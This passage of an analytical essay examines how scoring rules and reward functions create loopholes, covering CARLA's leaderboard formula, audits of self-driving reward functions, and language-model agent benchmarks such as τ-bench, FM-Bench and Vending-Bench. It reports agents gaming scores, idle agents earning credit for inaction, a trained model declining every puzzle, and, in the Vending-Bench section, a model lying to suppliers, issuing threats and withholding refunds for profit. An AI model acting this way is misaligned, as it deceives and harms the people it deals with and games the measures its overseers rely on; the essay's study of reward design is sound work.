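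| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Under the new rule, a single infraction lowers the score by almost as much as before. The result differs when infractions accumulate, because the rule adds their coefficients instead of multiplying them. CARLA calls the rule linear and states that early stopping "will no longer be valid".

### Does the new formula work?

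Suppose a car has a constant infraction rate, with coefficients that add up to k per kilometre on average, on a route of L kilometres. Its score after a fraction x of the route is 100x / (1 + kxL). The slope, 100 / (1 + kxL)², is always positive, so driving further always raises the score. The next table applies both formulas to a car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre on a 10.295 km route.

| Distance driven | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
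|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 km | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 3 km | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 5 km | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 10.295 km | 0.02 | 7.8 |

However, the new incentive to continue is weak. Driving the last 5.3 km adds 0.6 points, which is less than the random variation between submissions of the same car.

The formula works less well for a good driver. Suppose a car has completed 90% of a route without an infraction, and the only remaining danger is hitting one pedestrian. Stopping scores 90. Continuing scores 100 without a collision and 50 with one, so if the collision risk is q, the expected score is 100 - 50q. This falls below 90 when q exceeds 20%. The last tenth of a route contains about ten special situations, so a collision risk of about 2.2% in each would bring q to 20%.

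Version 2.0 had the same 20% threshold, because the first pedestrian collision halved the score there too. The threshold changed for cars that had already hit someone.

| Pedestrians already hit when 90% of the route is complete | Stopping pays in 2.0 if the risk exceeds | Stopping pays in 2.1 if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% |
| 8 or more | 20% | never |

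The new rule therefore removes the incentive to stop early mainly for bad drivers. That currently includes nearly all of them, and a car with TF++'s collision rate will hardly ever reach 90% cleanly. But as cars improve, stopping just before the end could become worthwhile again, at least for a car that can judge its own risk. The organisers could prevent this by adding a penalty for unfinished routes, but this would also push cars to continue when stopping is safer.

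Later collisions also remove a smaller share of the remaining score than they used to. The figures below are for a car that finishes its route and commits no other infractions.

| Collision | Score in 2.0, before and after | Share lost in 2.0 | Score in 2.1, before and after | Share lost in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pedestrian | 100 → 50 | 50% | 100 → 50 | 50% |
| Sixth pedestrian | 3.1 → 1.6 | 50% | 16.7 → 14.3 | 14% |
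| First vehicle | 100 → 60 | 40% | 100 → 58.8 | 41% |
| Sixth vehicle | 7.8 → 4.7 | 40% | 22.2 → 19.2 | 13% |

A sixth pedestrian collision lowers the score by only a few points under either rule. Under version 2.0 the score is already near zero after five, while under 2.1 the car keeps a moderate score even after six. If a car has driven half the route and hit five pedestrians, driving another 10% and hitting a sixth raises its score under 2.1 from 50 / 6 = 8.3 to 60 / 7 = 8.6, but lowers it under 2.0 from 1.6 to 0.9. Cars will stop if they can't gain by continuing, but a designer who cares most about pedestrians may find the 2.1 penalty too small.

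### Scores since the change

CARLA advises against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1, and published scores for TF++ show why. The scores all come from the same 20 validation routes, and the test town was withheld from training.

| Scoring rule | Source | Route completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, driving on | Zimmerlin and colleagues | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| 2.0, stopping early | Zimmerlin and colleagues | 10.9% | 3.73 |
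| Normalised, driving on | Gerstenecker and colleagues | 50.2% | 2.12 |
| 2.1, driving on | Koran and colleagues | 39.3% | 4.44 |

The car in the last row scored four times as much as the one in the first but completed less of the route. A reader who missed the change of formula could mistake this for a breakthrough. Researchers who kept a full list of infractions can recalculate a 2.0 score under the new rule, but this doesn't help if the car stopped early, because nobody knows what it would have hit on the rest of the route.

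Koran and colleagues used the 2.1 formula without early stopping and called the earlier official results flawed. They used the validation routes because, as they reported in March 2026, the official test server was inactive. So there is no good record of how teams responded to the new rule, and the argument that it prevents early stopping rests on arithmetic.

The old formula is still widely used elsewhere. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous situations, adopted the new one, but *SafeDrive* (2026) still multiplies the old factors when it reports results on Bench2Drive, a popular set of 220 short CARLA routes. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the old factors the "CARLA Leaderboard protocol". Readers therefore need to see the formula itself, because the leaderboard's name doesn't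 show which one was used.

The multiplication does less harm on Bench2Drive, where a route is about 150 metres long and has one dangerous situation. If that situation comes halfway, a car scores 50 whether it stops beforehand or hits a pedestrian and then finishes, so stopping gains nothing. *BLUE* (2026) notes that the old formula is more sensitive to infractions on Longest6 v2, whose routes are 1 to 2 km long, because more infractions can accumulate.

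Bench2Drive scores are also hard to compare. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two protocols, one that includes penalties for slow driving in the main score and one that reports speed separately and allows more time. The same driver, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second.

Bench2Drive also has a comfort score, which is another measure that rewards standing still. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts the share in which acceleration, turning and similar measures stay within set limits, as they always do when a car is stationary. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) compared eight drivers and found that comfort correlated almost perfectly with time spent stationary (r = 0.97), so the cars that got stuck most often scored highest. Correcting several programming errors didn't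 solve the problem, because stationary segments still counted as comfortable. Scoring comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06. Nobody appears to have parked a car deliberately to raise its comfort score, perhaps because most teams concentrate on the driving score.

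## Audits of published reward functions and the checks they yield

Teams found the loophole in CARLA's scoring rule because they were competing under it. Most reward functions appear in a single research paper and nobody competes under them, so people find flaws only by working through the formula. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars. They gathered 19 reinforcement learning papers, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in depth, mostly in correspondence with the researchers. They chose the papers by topic and venue, so their counts avoid the main weakness of case reports, which are selected because something went wrong.

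### Staying parked or crashing

The audit compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, a pair that almost anyone can rank. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave more points to the car that crashed. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Excluding it leaves six of eight.

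The table gives the estimated totals for seven of the nine.

| Task and year | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own example, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | -50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a route planner, 2020 | -3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| City driving, 2020 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | -1 | -10.1 | 0.8 |
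| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | -120 | -2,342 | -31 |

The crash penalties are larger than the points for a single time step but small compared with the points that accumulate over a drive. On the roundabout, a car at the ideal speed earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second. A crash loses 10 points, plus 1 for leaving the lane, which the car makes up for with less than a quarter of a second of driving. The crash also ends the run, so a car that crashes halfway through misses the points for the second half. A successful drive therefore still scores highest. The reward function goes wrong when the car can't drive safely, because it then scores driving badly above not driving.

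These totals are estimates. Many papers didn't give route lengths, so Knox and colleagues often assumed 1 km, and they assumed near-ideal driving up to the crash. For the crowd task, they report a crash total of -516, which leaves out the speed-dependent part of the penalty. The table uses the full formula, which reproduces their final result for that task.

### Indifference points

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but they could still accept far too much risk. To measure this, take a safe option, such as staying parked, and a gamble that ends in either success or a crash. The indifference point is the chance of success p at which both options have the same expected score:

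G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 - p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) - G(crash)) / (G(success) - G(crash))

This is the same break-even probability, calculated from totals for whole runs instead of points for single orders. Suppose a successful trip scores +100, a crash -900 and staying parked 0. The break-even probability of success is then p = 900 / 1,000 = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If the crash comes halfway through a trip, the car covers 9.5 trip lengths per crash. With trips of 10 km, driving therefore scores higher on average than parking for any car that crashes less than once every 95 km.

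For the intersection task, p is 0.835, so the reward function favours driving even if the car crashes on 16% of its crossings. For the crowd task, p is 0.962, which corresponds to about one crash in 26 trips. The routes are about 20 and 40 metres long, so these rates equal one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with accident statistics. By their rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than the crowd task's reward function would allow, which implies that such a driver crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and include quiet roads, while the test routes consist almost entirely of hazards. Even so, crashing at one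 intersection in six is unacceptable.

Realistic safety standards require much larger crash penalties. In the example with 10 km trips, the penalty must rise from 900 points to 19,950 to set a threshold of 2,000 km per crash, the estimate for drunk teenagers. That estimate assumes they have 37 times the crash risk of sober teenagers, so matching a sober teenager would take a penalty of about 750,000 points.

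One objection is that an agent in training crashes constantly, so with such a penalty it would correctly learn not to drive and never get the practice it needs to improve. The worry is well founded, since the language model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with their highest penalty declined every puzzle. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. If a success earns 100 points, an agent that succeeds on 60% of its trips scores above zero on average only if the penalty is below 150. At 95%, the limit is 1,900. The reduced penalty is only a temporary training aid, and the true score stays the same. This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

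### Hints and trial and error

The reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers gave points for ways of driving as well as for results, and those in another two arguably did. They rewarded cars for staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight, overtaking others or keeping their distance, and one took away points for changing lanes. These incentives usually help, but each can be wrong in some situation. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, gives a car a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

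Eight of these 13 papers were among the ten that the audit examined closely. None of the eight separated the hints from the outcome the researchers wanted, and none discussed whether the hints could change the best policy, which potential-based shaping is designed to prevent. The racing-game researchers noted that their cars didn't take the best line because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

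The trial-and-error tuning that all eight responding teams described can also distort later comparisons of learning methods, because a tuned reward function gives an unfair advantage to the method it was tuned for.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune a separate training aid, and they may change the score if an agent's behaviour shows that they had misunderstood what they wanted. If the shop's owner sees her agent skip every large order and realises that large orders matter more to her than she had thought, she should change the points. But if she lowers the penalty for mistakes from 10 to 4 only because the agent refuses to work, she is changing the task to suit the agent.

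### Eight checks

The audit condenses its findings into eight checks. A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a problem, while failing any of checks 5 to 8 is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for how the agent behaves, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| 2. Preference order | People agree that one run is better, but it scores lower |
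| 3. Indifference point | The score accepts more risk than people would |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained agents keep doing something unwanted that earns points |
| 5. Missing outcome | Something people care about has no effect on the score |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the points to make an agent perform better |
| 8. Incomplete description | The report omits the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end a run |

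Only one of the ten papers passed check 8 on its own. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers.

The shop's points fail check 2 if the owner would rather have an agent that gets 12 orders right and 8 wrong than one that does nothing. For check 3, a break-even probability of 2/3 means that one mistake cancels out two correct orders. If she wants at least three correct orders per mistake, the penalty should be 15.

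Her score also fails check 5, because a skipped order scores 0 even though the customer may never return, and a large order earns no more than a small one. In trying to improve the score, she could easily make it fail check 6. If she adds a 5-point penalty for every refund, and every wrong order leads to a refund, a mistake loses 15 points. The break-even probability then rises from 67% to 75%, which makes the agent more cautious even though she never decided that it should be.

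Check 5 doesn't guarantee that a new term will measure the right thing. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress and began with the share of the route completed. Under this term, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. They would prefer the second taxi, as would most passengers.

### Later audits

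Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same problems in driving research. Most of the reward functions they reviewed added up their terms, often without weights. Many gave the same penalty for a light bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and some rewarded distance even if the car was driving away from its destination. None adapted to context, such as weather or traffic. The review doesn't independently confirm the earlier audit, because at least six papers appear in both, and Abouelazm and colleagues didn't calculate scores for particular drives. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes researchers combining several goals into one number and testing only a few handmade versions.

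Abouelazm and colleagues also criticise the eight checks. They consider it impractical to verify by hand that a reward function never encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving. They suggest that software that generates dangerous traffic situations could do part of the checking. That seems right for finding unknown loopholes, but comparing the scores for a parked car and a crash takes only a few minutes of arithmetic, and most of the published reward functions failed that comparison.

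Reward functions for other kinds of robot have similar flaws. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the walking and crawling reward functions that come with HumanoidBench, a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts, one to make the robot hop while facing backwards and one to make it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies. The ratings are weak evidence because there were only two raters, both of them authors, but the scripts' scores don't depend on anyone's judgement.

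In another task from the same study, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One trained policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. This is a clear case of a missing outcome, and a video might not show how hard the arm was pressing.

### Measuring agreement with people

Finding one badly ranked pair of runs shows that a score has a flaw, but not how serious it is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks pairs of runs, and the designer counts the pairs that the score ranks the same way (P) and the opposite way (Q). If there are no ties, the coefficient is

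(P - Q) / (P + Q)

Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is 1 if a person and the score order every pair of options the same way, and -1 if they disagree on every pair. Suppose a safe drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash -50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash then averages 4, so the score ranks it above staying parked. A cautious person might prefer to stay parked. The safe drive, staying parked, the crash and the gamble form six pairs. If the person and the score disagree only on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, the coefficient is (5 - 1) / 6 = 0.67.

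In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the coefficient helps people design reward functions. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see 15 pairs of video clips, the clip an expert preferred in each pair, and the points their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of runs on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

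With so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but the result for the five is still informative. Their average was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. Since each person's number was between 0 and 1, one person's reward must have worked almost perfectly and the other four must have almost never produced a landing on the pad. All the participants had advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work, and those without the coefficient adjusted their weights 50 times on average.

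Another approach is to calculate the weights from people's preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, ask for preferences between invented outcomes instead of real runs. For a pandemic policy, one outcome might have few critical cases and a long lockdown, while another has more cases and looser rules. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights. The resulting reward functions matched the intended ones much better than those that a language model wrote directly, even when the model had a very detailed description of what to reward. However, the preferences came from a formula or another language model, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

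### When no weights will do

Sometimes no choice of weights gives the result a designer wants. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on speed and accuracy. If speed has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 - w, the totals are 10w, 4 and 10 - 10w. Either 10w or 10 - 10w is always at least 5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total.

If only long-run averages matter, the weighted sum is right to reject (4, 4), because an owner who alternates between the two extreme policies averages 5 on each goal, compared with the balanced policy's 4. But if every run has to be reasonably fast and reasonably accurate, neither extreme policy is useful, and the designer needs a different kind of rule.

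One option is to require at least 3 points on each goal in every run, a hard limit that only the balanced policy meets. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, supports such limits by keeping a cost separate from the reward. *Safe CoR* (2024) describes one task in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazard zones, and entering a zone counts as a violation. Researchers look for the policy with the highest reward whose cost stays within a limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later suite that also has a separate cost, but *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of the cost depends on the task.

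Researchers still have to choose the cost limit, and their choices differ. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) notes that earlier work on Safety Gym allowed a cost of 25, while its own experiments allow 0. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 20. An agent with a cost of 22 would therefore count as safe only under the limit of 25. A strict limit can also keep an agent from completing its task. In tasks where a robot has to push a box past obstacles, earlier methods either hit the obstacles or got stuck.

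Similar agents can also get very different results under a limit. If the shop's owner allows one wrong order in 20, an agent passes if it gets 9 orders right, gets 1 wrong and skips 10, but fails if it gets 18 right and 2 wrong. An agent already within the limit gains nothing by making fewer mistakes. If the limit applies only to the average cost, an agent can meet a limit of 20 by alternating between runs with costs of 0 and 40.

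Evaluators can avoid choosing a limit by reporting each result separately. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives the total reward, the average cost and the worst cost, so a reader would notice the runs with a cost of 40. But there may be no overall winner. None of the three example policies beats another on both goals, so anyone choosing one must still decide how much each goal matters. Readers may also sort the table by its most prominent column and ignore the rest.

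Ranked priorities replace weights with an order of goals, in which each goal matters only if the ones above it are tied. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving agent that ranks correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort in this way. If a shop owner strictly ranks avoiding mistakes above filling orders, the best agent is an idle one, because only doing nothing guarantees zero mistakes. Designers therefore add thresholds below which a difference doesn't count, but they then have to choose the thresholds. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer rulebooks, which rank policies by the rules they break and can include rules for when other rules give way, though people still have to agree on the order of the rules.

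Knox and colleagues propose converting every outcome into money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. Some outcomes already have prices. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, which makes avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. In the shop, if a correct order earns $4 and a wrong one costs $12 in refunds and postage, the penalty should be three times the reward.

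Setting point values in money gives the owner a reason for them, and she can check them against her accounts. But a price for a passenger's fear or a customer's lost trust is much harder to justify, and prices based on what people would pay give more weight to those who can pay more. If each unit of an outcome has a fixed price, the score is also still a weighted sum, so it can't select the policy that scores (4, 4). Money is probably the best choice where most consequences already have prices, as in a shop, and a poor one where the main consequence is injury.

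### Testing a score before release

Designers can find many of these faults before training an agent, using only the scoring function, a few simple scripts and some recorded runs.

1. Score an idle policy, a random one, one that quits partway and one that repeats whatever earns points. If any of them beats a run that people consider competent, change the rule before going further.
2. Collect pairs of runs that people can rank confidently, and count how often the score agrees. Include at least one choice between a safe option and a gamble, to check how much risk the score accepts.
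3. Halve and double each point value in turn, rescore the same runs and see whether the ranking changes.

The table applies steps 1 and 3 to the shop. The agent in the third and fourth rows gets 60% of its orders right, and the random policy gets one out of 20 right.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty 5 | Score, penalty 10 | Score, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts only the ten easy orders | 9 | 1 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
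| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quits after ten orders | 6 | 4 | 10 | -10 | -50 |
| Attempts every order | 12 | 8 | 20 | -20 | -100 |
| Acts at random | 1 | 19 | -90 | -185 | -375 |

The agent that attempts only easy orders comes first at all three penalties, so the owner can rely on that result without knowing the exact cost of a mistake. The ranking of the next three policies reverses between penalties of 5 and 10. With a penalty above 7.5, the 60% agent scores more the earlier it quits, much like the cars in CARLA. Before publishing a ranking of such agents, the owner needs to find out whether a mistake costs her more than 1.5 times what a correct order earns.

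A policy that repeats the same action could expose a different fault. If customers can cancel and reorder, and the score counts every refill as a new order, an agent that fills the same easy order 100 times gets 500 points, five times the score for a perfect day. Counting each customer's order only once would fix this, but no change to the penalty would.

Step 3 shows how the ranking of existing runs depends on the points, but not how agents would behave if developers retrained them on the new values. The scripts also test only loopholes that someone has thought of. Designers should therefore repeat the first two steps with runs from trained agents, starting with the highest-scoring runs, because those are the most likely to reveal loopholes the designers missed.

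## Scores in benchmarks for language-model agents

Many recent benchmarks give a language model a job that a person might do, such as answering an airline's customers or running a company for several simulated years. The model receives instructions and tools, and software grades its work. The designers face the same choices as the shop's owner, starting with how many points an agent gets for doing nothing.

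### What inaction earns on τ-bench

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers and can look up and change records in an airline's or retailer's database. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, grading compares the database at the end of the conversation with a target state. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, if a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, so the target is an unchanged database.

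Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that only returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at about 35%. If the airline scores were rescaled so that the empty-reply agent got 0 and a perfect agent got 100, the GPT-4o agent would score about -5.

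The airline set has 50 tasks, 19 of which are impossible. An agent that correctly refuses ten of the impossible tasks and completes eight of the possible ones passes 18 tasks, one fewer than an agent that does nothing.

Leaving the ticket alone is the right outcome and deserves credit. But the grading gives the same score to an agent that read the ticket rules and refused as to one that never looked. A customer could easily distinguish them, because only the first would explain the refusal. Requiring an explanation would remove most of the idle agent's points. Reporting possible and impossible tasks separately would at least show readers where an agent's points came from.

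τ-bench also has a reliability measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. This measure favours the idle agent even more. If an agent passes a task 60% of the time, it passes four times in a row only 13% of the time. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38% however large k is.

Researchers have since corrected the tasks, but mostly for other faults. A Princeton leaderboard page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems. These problems include wrong answer keys, answer keys that break the airline's own policy and requests for dates that have passed. A companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers the remaining 26 tasks. An idle agent can still pass the impossible tasks among them. According to systems-analysis.ru, the maintainers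 released further corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated. The 38% therefore applies to the original airline set, and evaluators would need to run an idle agent on the newer sets to find its score there.

### FM-Bench, term by term

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FM-Bench*, had language models manage a simulated football club for 20 years. A model buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and answers to a board that can fire it. For a club that has gained value, the score is

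18 × ln(1 + H/60) + 10 × ln(1 + V/40) + 6 × ln(1 + M/80)

H stands for honours, with 100 points for a league title and 20 for a top-four finish. V is the rise in the club's net worth since the start and M is the value of its squad, both in millions of the game's currency and adjusted for inflation. If the club has lost value, the middle term is calculated with the same formula but is negative.

| Rule | Behaviour the designers want to prevent |
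|---|---|
| Logarithms in all three terms | Piling up one kind of success and neglecting the others |
| V and M use averages over the last three seasons | Making the club look valuable just before the end |
| Cash above three years' wages counts at 30% | Hoarding money |
| Squad value has its own term | Selling the players and winning on cash |
| An early end shrinks a positive score | Letting the club fail once the score is high |
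| An early end leaves a negative score unchanged | Getting fired to make a loss smaller |

Because of the logarithm, the first title adds 17.7 points, the second 8.7 and the third 5.9. The eleventh adds 1.6 points, about as much as raising V from 400 to 477.

Because excess cash is discounted, spending it on a player can raise a club's net worth. Suppose a club buys a player at his market value of 40 million. Net worth counts players at 80% of their value, so he adds 32 million. If the club pays from excess cash, which counted as only 12 million, its net worth rises by 20 million. If it pays from ordinary cash, its net worth falls by 8 million. The designers intended the gain to encourage clubs to spend idle money.

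Wang and colleagues are less sure about the second case, because the purchase also raises the squad term. Take a club with V at 400 and M at 200 that pays from ordinary cash and keeps the player for the last three seasons. V falls to 392, which loses 0.18 points, while M rises to 240, which gains 0.80. Before wages, buying the player at full price therefore improves the club's score by about 0.6 points. A wage of 15 million a year would roughly cancel this gain, but a lower one wouldn't. They acknowledge that their protection against such purchases is an empirical claim and not a theorem. They rejected an earlier variant of the score because such purchases gained points under it again.

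If a run ends early, the designers multiply a positive score by 0.8 × (t/20)^1.5, where t is the number of years completed. A raw score of 60 becomes 17 after ten years and 31 after 15. Being fired as manager doesn't end the run straight away, because the model can restart up to three times at a further discount. Applying the multiplier only to positive scores avoids a fault in the shop's scoring, which also multiplies negative scores, so breaking rules could raise a score from -20 to -5.

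Wang and colleagues prove that ending a run earlier never helps if the raw score stays the same. In practice, the raw score may change as the run continues. A manager at -10 who expects to finish at -30 would do better to stop and keep the -10. The researchers note that their proof doesn't cover such cases, and they rely on automated tests to look for them.

### Are FM-Bench's constants right?

Wang and colleagues call the weights (18, 10 and 6) and the divisors (60, 40 and 80) "calibration constants, not derived quantities". They tuned these numbers on four scripted policies and froze them before scoring any model. They accepted an adjustment only if the scripts stayed in the expected order, the gap between careful and passive scripts stayed wide, the best script scored above zero in every simulated world, and top scores didn't bunch together.

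| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Script that can read hidden information | 95.5 |
| Best language model (Claude Fable 5) | 90.9 |
| Weakest language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 36.9 |
| Careful script without hidden information | 17.1 |
| Idle | -0.9 |
| Random | -17.2 |

The idle policy ends with a score close to zero, so a positive score means roughly that the manager did better than doing nothing. This is much more informative than τ-bench's original scale. The four scripts get sensible scores, but that doesn't show whether the ranking of 15 models depends on the constants.

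The published results include every model's honours and final score for one of the three worlds in which each model played against scripted clubs, which allows a rough check of how the honours weight affects the ranking. Recalculating the scores with the weight halved to 9 or doubled to 36 leaves the top four models in the same order, and below them only adjacent models swap places.

The weight matters more in the Arena, where all the models compete in one league. Grok 4.5 came fifth there with 520 honours points, behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had 200 points each but richer clubs. Raising the honours weight from 18 to 20 would move Grok to third. Only 1.2 points separated these three models, and Wang and colleagues advise readers to treat such small gaps as ties. Neither check shows how the models would have played under different weights.

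Models that kept less of their net worth in idle cash tended to score higher (rank correlation -0.50). This is weak evidence that hoarding cash is bad management, because the scoring function itself discounts idle cash. Claude Opus 4.8 apparently understood the discount and wrote in its notes that it should spend its reserves on players, but it finished the Arena with about 2,100 million unspent.

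The strongest association was with cutting long-term investment in the last four years (-0.58). That makes sense for a manager whose score stops counting after year 20, since a youth academy takes years to pay off, but an owner who plans to keep the club would probably want the investment to continue. A fixed end date gives agents an incentive to run the club down, and the three-season average only slightly shifts the timing of that incentive.

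### A score in dollars

Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, scores agents in dollars, without weights. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score in the second version is the agent's balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. This version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and reduced the scoring to that one figure. Agents therefore have more chances to treat people well or badly, but their conduct affects the score only if it changes the final balance.

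A news report, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, describes a contest that Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, ran between models. Claude Opus 5 won with a record profit of $11,182. It lied to suppliers about having better offers, made threats in business emails and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It also broke 11 agreements with competitors, a practice GPT-5.6 Sol had started by persuading rivals to accept a minimum price and then undercutting them.

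If an agent owes a customer $3 and ignores the complaint, it ends the year richer than if it had paid, unless the customer's anger reduces later sales by at least $3. An evaluator could deduct a charge for every ignored complaint, but the charge would have to exceed the refund to deter the agent. With a charge of $2, the agent would still gain $1 by ignoring the customer.

Setting a penalty for the broken agreements is harder, because some of them were agreements to fix prices. Keeping those agreements would have hurt customers, and a fixed penalty for every broken promise would punish an agent for leaving a cartel. The evaluator would have to decide which promises an honest business should make.

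The contest shows that a model can reach a high balance while behaving dishonestly, but not that the dollar score caused the dishonesty. Nobody ran the same models under a score that penalized lying. The models may also have behaved differently because they were competing or because, according to the news report, they knew they were in a simulation.

### Several measures instead of one

*YC-Bench* (2026) has an agent run a simulated start-up, where it must work out its employees' hidden skills from the results of their tasks. According to its documentation, the benchmark has no single score and instead reports whether the company survived, how much money it had at the end, how many tasks it finished on time, finished late or cancelled, and how much prestige it gained in four fields.

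Separate measures let readers apply their own priorities, but each one can still mislead. The documentation suggests averaging the final funds over surviving runs only. Suppose a cautious agent survives all ten of its runs, ending five with $200,000 and five with $20,000. A reckless agent also ends five runs with $200,000 but goes bankrupt in the other five. The reckless agent has the higher average, $200,000 against $110,000, because the average excludes its bankruptcies. Readers who also check the survival rate can see that it went bankrupt in half its runs.

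Researchers who want a single number can write their own. The documentation's example gives 0 to a bankrupt company and otherwise combines three parts:

- 0.4 × final funds / $500,000, with the fraction capped at 1
- 0.3 × share of accepted tasks finished on time
- 0.3 × average prestige / 8, with the fraction capped at 1

A company with $120,000, a 90% completion rate and a prestige of 4.2 would score 0.52. The completion part rewards taking on little work. A surviving agent that finishes the one easy task it accepts gets the full 0.3, while one that finishes 85 of 100 tasks gets 0.255. The part for funds discourages this, since a company with almost no work earns almost no money. The best amount of work to accept therefore depends on the weights, which the documentation gives only as an example.

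### Charging for computation

ARC-AGI-3 leaves an agent's thinking out of its score. *AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests memory systems for agents that control spacecraft, deducts simulated energy for some of it. An agent reads 30 turns of mission history and then carries out a task that depends on them. In one repair task, the agent can reuse a result from the history or request a new computation, which uses 30 of its 300 units of energy.

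| Computations requested before a correct answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 70 |

A wrong or missing answer scores 0. If an agent thinks a remembered result is right with probability p, reusing it has an expected score of 100p. If one computation always gives the right result, requesting it scores 90, so the agent should rely on its memory only when p is above 90%. Deducting 30 points per computation would lower the threshold to 70%.

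In this task, an agent with no useful memory can get 90 points by always recomputing, if it can still specify the right computation. Good memory adds at most ten points. A ten-point difference may be reasonable given the energy that recomputing uses on a spacecraft, but it makes the task a weak test of memory. Like most tests for language models, the task also doesn't deduct points for wrong guesses, although a wrong setting could damage the equipment.

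A transport task in the same benchmark combines energy with safety. For a completed delivery, the score is

100 × (lowest energy for a safe route / energy used) - 25 × blocked moves - 15 × hazardous moves

The scoring function caps the fraction at 1 and raises negative scores to 0. An agent that takes a safe route but uses 20% more energy than necessary scores 83.3, while one that takes a low-energy shortcut across a single hazard scores 85. That shortcut outscores any safe route that uses at least 18% more energy than necessary. If mission planners would never accept that trade, a larger penalty for hazards would correct the ranking.

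### Rubrics and the reward for saying more

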